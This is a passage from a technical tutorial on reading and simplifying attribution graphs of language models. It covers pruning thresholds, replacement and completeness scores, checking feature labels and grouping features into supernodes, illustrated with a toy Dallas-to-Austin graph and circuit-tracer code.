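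At a node threshold of 0.9, the toy graph loses only its error node. The shares of the three remaining inputs to "Austin" must now sum to 1, so Texas's share rises from 0.50 to 0.56. "Dallas" becomes the only input to Texas, with a share of 1, and the graph no longer shows that one-fifth of Texas's input came from the error node.

| Edge | Score | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| Texas → Austin | 0.56 | 29% |
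| Dallas → Texas | 0.56 | 59% |
| "say a capital" → Austin | 0.33 | 76% |
| capital → "say a capital" | 0.30 | 92% |
| Dallas → Austin | 0.11 | 98% |
| Dallas → "say a capital" | 0.03 | 100% |

An edge threshold of 0.98 or 0.95 removes only the last edge. A threshold of 0.9 also removes the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar shortcut, and a tight edge threshold could have removed it from the graph, making the route through Texas look like the only one.

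### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes a person can interpret. Every path traced back from the answer ends at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of path strength that ends at tokens. In the toy graph, "Dallas" accounts for 0.53 of the path strength and "capital" for 0.27, so the score is 0.80. The error node accounts for the other 0.20.

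The completeness score is computed from the share of each feature's and logit's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. These shares are averaged, weighted by influence. "Austin" has a share of 0.9 and a weight of 1, Texas has 0.8 and 0.5, and "say a capital" has 1.0 and 0.3. The score is (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 1.80, or 0.89.

Completeness gives partial credit, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, while the replacement score is higher when explanations go all the way back to the prompt. The gap between the scores widens as paths get longer. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 for paths of any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) for a two-step path and 0.41 for a four-step path.

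This probably explains most of the difference between transcoder types. On one sample prompt, the largest transcoders for 18L gave these scores before pruning:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types miss about the same amount at each step, but paths in a per-layer graph have more steps. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length given earlier (2.3 for cross-layer graphs, 3.7 for per-layer graphs) gives 0.60 and 0.40. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck. Across the researchers' test prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

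A low replacement score for a per-layer graph therefore means that a person tracing back from the answer is more likely to hit an error node before reaching the prompt. The graph's individual edges aren't necessarily worse. If only the last step or two matter for the question, completeness is the more relevant score.

Both scores can also be computed on pruned graphs, with every deleted node counted as an error. Pruning the toy graph at 0.8 with the pseudocode deletes "capital" and lowers the replacement score from 0.80 to 0.53 and completeness from 0.89 to 0.74. A published score may have been computed before or after pruning, so it helps to check which.

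Neither score applies to the diagram of labelled boxes that a person publishes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because such diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise an arithmetic prompt as a maths problem. They use the two scores mainly to compare transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method works badly, not as targets to optimise.

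### What a tighter threshold costs

For one acronym prompt, the researchers published the same graph at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. By then the program is deleting nodes that matter quite a lot to the answer, so someone who wants a smaller graph would probably lose less by merging similar features than by lowering the threshold further.

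Completeness is lower than the threshold in every row. Some gap is expected because influential error nodes can survive pruning, and their influence counts toward the threshold but not toward completeness.

This table has no obvious stopping point. Each step down makes the graph easier to read but explains less, and the right balance depends on what the reader wants to know. A graph of 27 nodes may be enough for a rough idea of the main route to the answer, but a claim that the model has no second route would need a much fuller graph.

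### Settings in use

Ameisen and colleagues use thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. They describe the choice as arbitrary, having set the values by hand to keep important paths while reducing the graph to a manageable size. These settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

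Pruning settings vary among users. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested whether a language model can group features into supernodes. They used two node thresholds on Gemma-2-2B and left the library's other settings at their defaults.

| Where | Nodes | Edges | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.98 | About a tenth of the nodes |
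| circuit-tracer's command line (PyPI) | 0.8 | 0.98 | Not given |
| Code example by Hanna and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.95 | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, graphs that people had already annotated | 0.7 | Default | About 585 features |
| Patel and colleagues, capital-city and Wikipedia prompts | 0.4 | Default | 40 to 80 nodes |

The annotated Dallas link in the previous section sets the pruning threshold to yet another value, 0.6. Differences between two published graphs may therefore come from their thresholds as much as from their models.

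The same threshold can give graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the graph for the acronym prompt kept 27 nodes, while the graphs in the 2026 study kept about 585 features. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so these figures don't isolate a cause, and there are probably several.

The threshold sets the share of influence to keep, so the number of nodes kept depends on how concentrated the influence is. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 800 nodes if 1,000 nodes have equal influence, but fewer than ten if ten nodes have nearly all of it. Longer prompts and less sparse transcoders spread influence over more features. So do per-layer transcoders, which the 2026 study used, because every feature in a chain that repeats one signal gets credit for the same path, and the program has to keep many of them to reach the threshold.

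Graph size also depends on the number of target tokens. At the same threshold, a graph for "Austin" alone will often be smaller than one for the ten most likely tokens.

Error nodes can cause pruning to remove most of the features. There is only one error node for each layer and position, but if the transcoders reconstruct the model poorly, a few of them can have most of the influence. They then make up most of the influence that the threshold keeps, so few features survive. A small, clean-looking graph can therefore be a sign that the method failed on the prompt, and the replacement score will usually show this.

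On long prompts, part of the selection happens before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues describe a version of the algorithm that starts at the logits, estimates which nodes are most influential, calculates the edges into them, and repeats until it reaches a set number of nodes. It counts every node it hasn't explored as an error. Features it never explored can't appear in the graph at any pruning threshold.

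### What pruning can hide

Because the first step takes absolute values, influence doesn't distinguish support from suppression. A feature that adds 2.0 to the "Austin" logit and one that subtracts 2.0 get the same share. If both are active, their effects cancel, but both rank as important. The original edge weights keep their signs, so a person can check them after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. That would stop suppression from inflating the ranking, but a node that only suppresses others would then have no influence and disappear from the graph.

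Features that suppress wrong answers are especially easy to miss. In the Michael Jordan example, basketball features lower the "football" logit. The program weights each logit by its probability, so the more strongly these features suppress "football", the less influence it assigns them for doing so. If "football" drops out of the ten most likely tokens, the default graph leaves it out.

A feature can also decide the answer while having little influence. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" follows. The larger models had features for the planned word that were already active at "is". Only a small proportion of the total influence passed through these features, even when the model correctly chose "an", probably because most of the influence came from features that call for an article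 and support "a" and "an" alike. Yet setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five on examples the models had got wrong improved performance considerably.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose general article features add 4.0 to the logits of both "a" and "an", accountant features add 0.5 to "an", and a bias toward the more common word adds 0.2 to "a". The model chooses "an", by 4.5 to 4.2. Without the accountant features it would choose "a", by 4.2 to 4.0. But the accountant features supply only 11% of the input to "an", and if ten features share that 11%, each has about 1% and could easily fall below the pruning threshold.

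Tracing the "an" logit minus the "a" logit helps more here than loosening the threshold because, as in the basketball example, subtracting removes what the two tokens have in common.

A step's absence from the pruned graph is also weak evidence that the model skipped it. Patel and colleagues built 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and pruned the graphs at 0.4. In one case, a manual check found no feature for the intermediate state or country in the pruned graph. The model may have jumped straight to the capital, but the feature may also have ranked too low to be kept at such a strict threshold, or the transcoders may never have learned it. Loosening the threshold would help to distinguish these explanations.

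### Checking whether a story survives

Since no threshold is correct, a person should find out whether their explanation depends on the one they used. This takes little computing time, because pruning doesn't require calculating the attributions again. The circuit-tracer library can save the raw graph to a file, and the function that prepares graphs for viewing accepts that file. Adapting the example by Hanna and colleagues, this code produces four versions from one saved graph:

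```
from circuit_tracer.utils import create_graph_files

for t in (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6):
    create_graph_files(
        graph_or_path="dallas.pt",
        slug=f"dallas-{round(t * 100)}",
        output_path="./graph_files/",
        node_threshold=t,
        edge_threshold=0.98,
    )
```

The viewer's control can't replace this, because it can only hide more of a graph that the program has already pruned.

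1. Look at the replacement and completeness scores of the unpruned graph. If error nodes account for most of the influence, try another prompt or other transcoders before spending time on labels.
2. Write down the explanation as a list of specific nodes and edges, such as a Texas feature at "Dallas" and its edge to "Austin". A vague claim like "the model uses geography" will survive almost any threshold.
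3. Prune at several node thresholds with the edge threshold fixed. For each version, record the number of nodes, the completeness score, and which of the listed nodes are present.
4. Choose one node threshold and vary the edge threshold, for example between 0.9 and 0.99. Watch for direct edges that bypass the main route.
5. For every node that disappears, compare its influence with that of the nodes just above and below the cut. If they are nearly equal, the threshold made the choice more or less arbitrarily.
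6. Check the signs of the edges into and out of each listed node, since the ranking ignores them.
7. If the question is about a choice between two tokens, repeat the check on the difference between their logits.

For the toy graph, with the pseudocode's rule, step 3 would give this record:

| Part of the explanation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
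| Texas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "say a capital" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| capital | Yes | No | No | No |

The route through Texas doesn't depend on the threshold within this range, so a person could report it and note the settings. The role of "capital" is visible only at 0.9, but it would be wrong to drop it for that reason. Its influence of 0.27 is just below the 0.30 of "say a capital", and the feature it feeds makes little sense without it. It is better to keep both and report that they appear only in the fuller graph.

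If a node appears at every threshold, this shows only that it has high influence in the local replacement model. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues treat the circuits in these graphs as hypotheses to test and refine with interventions. Nodes that appear at only some thresholds are good candidates for those tests, as is any weak feature that the explanation requires.

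## Reading and labelling individual features

A person has to open feature 15589 of layer 20, read the evidence about it and decide that "Texas" is a fair name before anyone can report that the model linked Dallas to Texas. Neuronpedia suggests names, but these are also interpretations, because a language model wrote them from much the same evidence.

### The evidence for a label

Most of the evidence for what a feature represents is example text. Hanna and colleagues describe running the transcoder over a large collection of texts, sorting each feature's activations into bands from weak to strong, and sampling texts from each band. The viewer highlights the tokens on which the feature is active. The strongest band is usually the most informative, but the position of the highlight can matter more than the topic of the text. One feature in their paper appears to be active at the end of plural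 noun subjects, which a person reading for topic would miss.

The weaker bands show whether the pattern holds at lower activations. They matter most when the feature is only weakly active on the prompt being studied, because the texts that activate it most strongly may show a different use of it. They are also harder to interpret because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, small activations are often polysemantic.

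To list the tokens that a feature promotes and suppresses, the program compares the feature's decoder vector d with the vector u(v) for each token v in the vocabulary:

```
direct effect on token v = u(v) · d
```

The list of tokens a feature promotes or suppresses covers only its direct effect on the output. A feature in an early or middle layer can act mainly through later layers, so its list may look random or even seem to contradict its label. For example, Neuronpedia labels one layer-0 feature of Gemma-2-2B "explains", but " explains" is the first token in the feature's list of suppressed tokens. This makes sense if the feature detects the word, because "explains" rarely comes twice in a row.

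The feature's neighbours in the graph are the only evidence specific to the prompt.

### Input features, output features and the middle

Input features activate on a particular token or a few closely related tokens and are common in early layers. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Output features, such as the "say DAG" feature in the same graph, promote particular next tokens and are common in late layers. Ameisen and colleagues find both types easy to label because a word in the example texts or the token list strongly suggests the name.

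Features in the middle layers are more abstract. The acronym graph has one for being "in an acronym", which no single token defines. The researchers name such features from the contexts in which they are active, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to.

It therefore makes sense to label from both ends inward:

1. Label the input features above each word of the prompt, checking that the same word is highlighted in text after text.
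2. Label the output features at the final position, using the promoted tokens and whatever follows the highlighted token in the examples.
3. Label the middle features, starting with those that have the strongest edges to features that already have names. Read their example texts before looking at the neighbours.

The order in step 3 guards against circular reasoning. If a person calls a feature "Texas" because it lies between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the graph, the graph is no longer evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The example texts have to support the name independently of the feature's position in the graph.

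Even an experienced annotator can find it hard to tell whether a feature detects something or promotes it. For example, one group in the annotated Dallas graph by Hanna and colleagues is named "capital cities / say a capital city", which leaves open whether its features detect capital cities or promote them as output.

### Neuronpedia's automatic labels

Neuronpedia's older labelling method, which the site's *oai_token-act-pair* page credits to OpenAI, gives a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly, with an activation value for each token. The language model then describes what the active tokens have in common. This works for input features but usually fails for "say X" features, because their active tokens share the token that comes next, and the method doesn't draw attention to that token.

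Lin introduced a replacement in June 2025. It still shows the labelling model the texts that activate the feature most strongly, but adds lists of the tokens the feature promotes most and the tokens immediately after the point of strongest activation. If the following tokens form a pattern, the labelling model must answer "say" plus the pattern. The model is also instructed to give short answers without padding such as "tokens related to". According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, the method is an attempt to replicate Anthropic's labeller and uses the top ten promoted tokens and 24 tokens of text around each peak.

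Lin's main example is feature 14110 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The old method produced only the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new method, the labelling model produced "say 8", because every following token was "8".

That is a better label, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Lin mentions that the feature's promoted tokens have nothing to do with the number 8, so the label depends entirely on what came next in the sampled texts. The feature may raise the probability of "8" through later layers, or it may detect a context in which "8" happens to follow. Setting the feature to a high value and watching the "8" logit would help show which.

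Another of Lin's examples is probably part of the Dallas graph. The old method described feature 5943 of layer 21 as a mix of locations, political words and code, while the new one used the tokens the feature promotes and labelled it "cities". The link to the annotated graph includes a feature with the same layer and number, at the word "is", in the "capital cities / say a capital city" group. If the graph uses the per-layer transcoders, as its Neuronpedia listing indicates, this is the same feature. The new label is close to the human annotator's but lacks the word "capital", which is the part that matters for this prompt.

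Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns that run over longer texts, though he had not yet found an example. At launch, he ran it only on layers 16 to 25, the last ten in the model. Of the 22 features pinned in the Dallas graph, 11 are in earlier layers. For the layer-0 "explains" feature, Neuronpedia used a simpler variant, *np_max-act*, which shows the labelling model the top tokens and texts but not the promoted tokens.

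A feature's label also depends on which model wrote it. Neuronpedia's page shows one feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "con" and GPT-4.1-nano labelled "science/tech". The text beside both labels is about a study population "non-consecutively included", so one model apparently named a piece of a word and the other named the subject. OpenAI's o3 gave another feature a label that contains a fragment of the model's reasoning. It is therefore worth opening a feature to check its label before relying on it.

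### What addition revealed

Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check a label against everything the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid of a against b. The plot completely describes the feature within this set of prompts. Diagonal lines mean that the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid of points means that it depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

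The researchers had already labelled these features from example texts, but the plots revealed many mistakes. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 came after the places in the texts where it was active. It was actually active when one of the numbers being added ended in 6 and the other in 9.

More example texts of the same kind might not have exposed the error. Of the 10,000 prompts, 1,000 have a sum that ends in 5. In 100 of those, the two numbers end in 6 and 9, in that order, or 200 if the order doesn't matter. All the addition examples on which the feature was active therefore fitted the wrong label. The counterexamples were sums like 47+28, which also end in 5 but don't activate the feature, and a viewer that collects active examples doesn't show them. The promoted tokens wouldn't have helped either, because the feature does promote numbers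 ending in 5.

The neighbours could have helped, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Let f be the feature's value before the threshold, measured from the threshold, so that the feature is active when f is positive. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, each number makes a separate contribution and the contributions add up. It follows that:

```
f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)
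```

If a feature receives separate inputs from two numbers and adds them, its totals for 6+9 and 7+8 have the same sum as its totals for 6+8 and 7+9. A detector of sums ending in 5 must be active on both 6+9 and 7+8, so that sum is positive. At least one of the totals for 6+8 and 7+9 must then also be positive, which makes the feature active on a sum that doesn't end in 5. Detecting sums ending in 5 therefore requires an intermediate step, which is provided by features for particular pairs of digits. The researchers call these lookup table features. If a feature's only inputs come from the two separate numbers, "sum ends in 5" cannot be the right label.

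The researchers also struggled to distinguish features that track a number's rough size at different scales. They couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or just appeared to because those inputs were common in the example texts.

Researchers can't draw a plot like this for a feature labelled "harmful request". Every addition prompt is defined by two numbers and has one right answer, but harmful requests have no complete list, no small set of dimensions to vary and no agreed boundary. A feature with that label might respond only to requests about weapons, to a particular tone, or to the early signs of a refusal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" lump together features with specialised roles at different depths of the model. If researchers misread features for adding two numbers, they are unlikely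 to be more accurate with features for many slightly different kinds of refusal.

### Several meanings, or one that is too broad

Some features have no single right label. In the Michael Jordan graph for 18L, the researchers kept a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Someone who read only the texts where it is most active would label it "synergy" and not see why it belonged in a graph about basketball. They could avoid this by checking how active the feature is on the prompt and reading texts where it is about as active. A label like "Michael Jordan (also synergy)" records both uses, so a later reader won't assume that the feature is active only for the athlete.

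A label that is too broad is harder to notice because it doesn't look wrong. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature should be active on all twelve, but they found only features that were active on some of them, and these became narrower as the transcoder grew. The researchers say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

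Training is part of the cause. The sparsity penalty rewards a transcoder for using few features at once, so a specific feature can take over cases from a general one. The general feature may then cover American cities other than New York and Los Angeles, but its top examples won't show that those two are missing. Human and automatic labels can also both miss the pattern. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature whose short human label was too simple and whose automatic label also seemed somewhat inaccurate. The feature's top texts suggested that it responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument.

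### How much an imperfect label matters

Ameisen and colleagues say that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. They report this from experience rather than as an experimental result, but there is a good argument for it. The program calculates the edges without using the labels, so a poor label doesn't change them. A label also only has to be right about the feature's role on one prompt. For the acronym, it doesn't matter which spellings of "digital" a feature prefers, because only the initial D is relevant.

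The argument fails when the label is wrong about what the reader wants to know. For a reader studying how the model adds, labelling the lookup feature "sum ends in 5" makes it seem that the model has the last digit one step earlier than it does.

Studies of feature descriptions have mostly used sparse autoencoders, so their figures may not apply exactly to transcoders. These studies measure two kinds of failure, which affect a graph differently. A feature can stay inactive on text that fits its label, or it can be active on text that doesn't.

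Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features stay inactive on text that should activate them. They had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's examples, then counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers had first removed rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% for texts that did activate the feature, so poorly written texts don't explain the failures. In early trials, adding automatically generated feature labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature,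 apparently because some labels were too general.

The failures are more common in languages with less training text. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels on Gemma-3-27B, choosing features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive on 7% to 15% of English paraphrases, depending on the layer, and on up to 30% of Serbian versions. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in Serbian Cyrillic, but active on the same sentence in Latin script. Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as inactive may have been active earlier in the sentence.

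This kind of failure does limited harm in a graph for one English prompt, because the graph contains only features that were active on that prompt. It matters more when someone claims that the same circuit handles other wordings or languages.

A feature that is active for the wrong reason can mislead a reader even on a single prompt. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into non-reasoning text activated 45% to 90% of them, depending on the model and dataset. A language model wrote counterexamples for the rest, and no feature passed every test. The criteria were strict, and a feature that responds to "wait" could still play some part in reasoning, but labelling it "reasoning" would go far beyond the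 evidence.

Good labels carry information about what activates a feature. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used a label to pick which of two similar texts activated a feature. With the best labelling method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, while guessing would average 25.

Anthropic's researchers found human labels more reliable than their automatic ones. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts sorted features into five categories to diagnose failures of automatic interpretation. Their judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against a reference set made with more time per feature. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect. When software extended the experts' judgements to other features, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.29. Quick human labels are therefore not a safe standard, but they were much more accurate than automatic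 extrapolation from them.

### A test for a label

The addition error suggests testing a label on texts where a rival label would predict a different response from the feature. If a person has labelled feature 15589 "Texas", for example, it might instead respond to the word "Dallas" or to large American cities.

| New text | "Texas" | The word "Dallas" | Large American cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They call it the Lone Star State" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
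| "We landed in Houston at noon" | Active | Inactive | Active |
| "Her brother Dallas plays the cello" | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "Chicago has cold winters" | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The person labelling a feature has to make predictions before seeing its activations, because afterwards it is easy to decide that the name of a brother called Dallas counts as a reference to Texas.

1. Write the label as a claim about when the feature is active, and list two or three plausible rivals.
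2. Write about ten texts that should activate the feature, in varied wording, and ten similar ones that should not. Include some that use the likely trigger words in an unrelated sense.
3. Record a prediction for every text, including the token at which the feature should be active.
4. Run the texts through the model with the same transcoders as the graph, and compare the activations with the feature's activation on the original prompt.
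5. Count the two kinds of error separately. Many unexpected activations mean that the feature covers more than the label says, and many missed texts mean that it covers less.

With circuit-tracer, step 4 takes two lines per text once the model is loaded:

```
logits, acts = model.get_activations("Her brother Dallas plays the cello")
acts[20, :, 15589]   # layer 20, every position, feature 15589
```

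If the label fails, the person should rewrite it and test the new version on fresh texts, because the old texts helped shape the new label. For an output feature, the texts should also include contexts where the predicted token comes next for a different reason. A single line such as "calc: 47+28=" would have exposed the mistake in the label "sum ends in 5".

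## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

After labelling, several features often have nearly the same name. In the acronym graph, for example, the three "digital" features matter only because the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit, called a supernode.

Each member of a supernode is a node, which represents a feature at one position in the prompt. In the annotated Dallas graph, the same feature can therefore be in the "Texas" group at "Dallas" and outside it at "is". Groups also vary in size. In the acronym graph, the group that promotes D as the next letter has six features, and the one that promotes A as the letter after that has one.

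### Why one role needs several features

One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder divides a general concept among narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders of different sizes on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". In a transcoder with 300,000 features, they found a "during" feature that was active on six of the prompts. In one with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were each active on only one prompt. A smaller transcoder would leave less grouping to do, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

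Another cause is amplification, where similar features at successive layers pass on the same signal, as in the seven-step Copenhagen path. The residual stream of many models grows much larger from layer to layer. One conjecture is that later layers write new information at a larger scale instead of erasing the old, which normalisation then shrinks. To keep an early signal strong enough to use, the model has to add to it repeatedly. With per-layer transcoders, each repetition can add another feature to the graph.

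Split features tend to act in parallel, and merging them loses little if they have the same effects on the prompt. Amplifying features form a chain, and merging them hides its steps. The person grouping them usually wants this, unless something else happens partway along the chain.

### Grounds for grouping

Ameisen and colleagues group features on several grounds and choose among them according to the claim they want to illustrate:

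- The features are active in similar contexts, as the passages in the viewer show.
- They have similar token effects, which means that they respond to similar input tokens or promote similar output tokens.
- They have similar edges, with inputs from the same nodes or outputs to the same nodes.

Similar contexts are probably enough to justify grouping the "Dallas" features. Features that promote capital cities may be active in passages with little in common, so their promoted tokens are a better guide. Middle-layer features often have uninformative token lists, so their edges matter more.

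Features with similar contexts and token effects can still affect a model's answer differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two "green" features in similar middle layers, active on the same token. The top passages for both were computer code about green, and both features promoted green-related tokens. Most people would probably have merged them, but inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged.

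The two features have different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changed the answer leads to features for naming colours, including a "say green" feature. The other leads to features for hex codes, the notation that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

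The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five features that looked alike. In each set, inhibiting only one of the features changed the answer. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each set by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
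| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first two scores are barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had picked features that looked alike. Downstream features helped more, but even with all the evidence the ranking was far from reliable. The researchers tested only ten sets and present the work as preliminary. They also ranked downstream features by typical strength over many texts, whereas an attribution graph gives the edges for a single prompt. Still, the result is a good reason to compare two features' outgoing edges before merging them.

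### Two checks on a group

Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

The requirement that features in a supernode promote each other can't apply to every pair, because edges only run forward through the layers. Two features in the same layer have no edge between them, and any edge between features in different layers goes only one way. In practice, the check is that no member clearly suppresses another.

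The sign check matters because opposite effects cancel. Suppose one member adds 2.0 to the "say Austin" feature and another subtracts 1.8. The group adds only 0.2, so it looks nearly irrelevant, although each member has a strong effect. *ADAG* (2026), which proposes an automatic grouping method, reports that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. Grouping by inputs alone can therefore put features that cancel in the same group. A later experiment that changes the whole group at once would then show a weaker effect than its members could have separately.

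A direct edge doesn't always show whether a feature's overall effect is positive or negative. Features often influence each other through several paths, and Ameisen and colleagues note that some of these paths can have opposite signs. For example, a feature might raise the "Austin" logit directly and also strengthen another feature that lowers that logit.

A bad group can also pass both checks. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and both support "Austin". A group containing both the "Dallas" and "Texas" features would pass, but the diagram would then go from a single box to the answer and lose the intermediate step that made the prompt worth studying. The checks can rule out some groups, but a person still has to decide which distinctions the explanation needs.

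### Edges between supernodes

Once the groups exist, the diagram needs an edge between each pair. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T like this:

```
              Σ over t in T of [ ext(t) · Σ over s in S of A'[t, s] ]
edge(S→T)  =  ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                            Σ over t in T of ext(t)
```

Here s and t are individual nodes in the source and target groups. The paper calls ext(t) frac_external, which probably means the share of a node's input that comes from outside its own group. A' appears to be a matrix of input shares like the one used for pruning. For each target node, the formula adds up its input from the source group. It then averages these totals, giving more weight to target nodes that depend more on outside input.

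Suppose a target group has two features with external shares of 0.9 and 0.4, and they receive 0.5 and 0.1 from the source group:

```
edge = (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.49 / 1.3 = 0.38
```

A plain mean of 0.5 and 0.1 would give 0.30. The weighted mean is higher because the feature with more outside input also gets more from this source. The other feature gets most of its input from its own group, so it is weaker evidence of what initially activates the group. This weighting suits amplification chains, where later features mostly repeat the signal from earlier ones.

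The numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. On this reading of the formula, the earliest member of any group has an external share of 1, because no other member comes before it. With shares of 1 and 0.4, the edge would be 0.39, almost the same.

The formula averages over the target features but sums over the source features, so a group's outgoing edges tend to get stronger as it gains members. For example, a group of ten features that each supply 3% of a target's input supplies 30% in total. A thick arrow out of a large group may represent many weak effects, so the diagram should give the number of members in each group.

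If A' contains absolute values, as the pruning matrix does, the result also has no sign, so the person has to check the original edges to see whether one group supports or suppresses another.

### The Dallas graph grouped three ways

A feature for Texan cities is a good test of these rules because it could reasonably be grouped with "Dallas", grouped with "Texas" or left on its own. The input shares below are invented, and each label stands for a single feature.

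| Target | Inputs |
|---|---|
| "Texas cities" | "Dallas" 0.9, other nodes 0.1 |
| "Texas" | "Texas cities" 0.6, "Dallas" 0.2, other nodes 0.2 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" 0.4, "say a capital" 0.4, "Texas cities" 0.2 |

If the cities feature joins "Texas", two features in that group receive input from "Dallas". The cities feature has an external share of 1 and receives 0.9, while the original "Texas" feature has an external share of 0.4 and receives 0.2. The edge is (0.9 + 0.08) / 1.4, or 0.70. The same calculation for the other groupings gives these results:

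| "Texas cities" goes | Dallas → Texas | Texas → "say Austin" | Dallas → "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Dallas" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With "Texas" | 0.70 | 0.60 | None |
| On its own | 0.20 | 0.40 | None |

The same underlying graph produces three different diagrams, depending on where the feature is grouped. When the feature joins "Dallas", the diagram has a shortcut from Dallas to the answer, like the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it joins "Texas", the shortcut disappears and the route through the state looks stronger. When it stays on its own, it becomes a third box that receives 0.90 from "Dallas" and sends 0.60 to "Texas" and 0.20 to "say Austin".

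The criteria for grouping don't always determine which supernode a feature belongs in. For example, a feature might activate on passages about Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, but rarely on passages about Texas as a whole. Those contexts would put it closer to "Dallas". If it also promotes the tokens "Texas" and "Texan", its token effects would put it with "Texas", while its edges might place it between the two.

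The claim that the graph is meant to support is a better guide to grouping the feature. Someone who only wants to show that the answer depends on the word "Dallas" could put the feature in the "Dallas" group. Someone who claims that the model uses the city to identify the state before it identifies the capital should probably leave the feature on its own. Whether the feature represents the state is part of what they are trying to find out, and adding it to the city group or the state group would assume the answer.

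A "say Austin" feature should stay separate from the "Austin" logit, because the logit is the score that the graph explains and the feature is part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues also keep "say DAG" separate from the "DAG" logit. In their graph, each group of features for a word also has a direct edge to the logit, which represents effects that reach the logit through attention heads without passing through another MLP layer. If "say DAG" and the logit shared a box, a reader couldn't tell these direct effects from the ones that go through "say DAG".

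There may also be features that represent Austin as a city. Their passages would be about Austin, while those for a "say Austin" feature would typically end just before the name. Both kinds can promote the token "Austin", so a person grouping by token effects would merge them. Merging them is harmless in a diagram about the role of Texas, but it would be misleading in one about when the model determines its answer.

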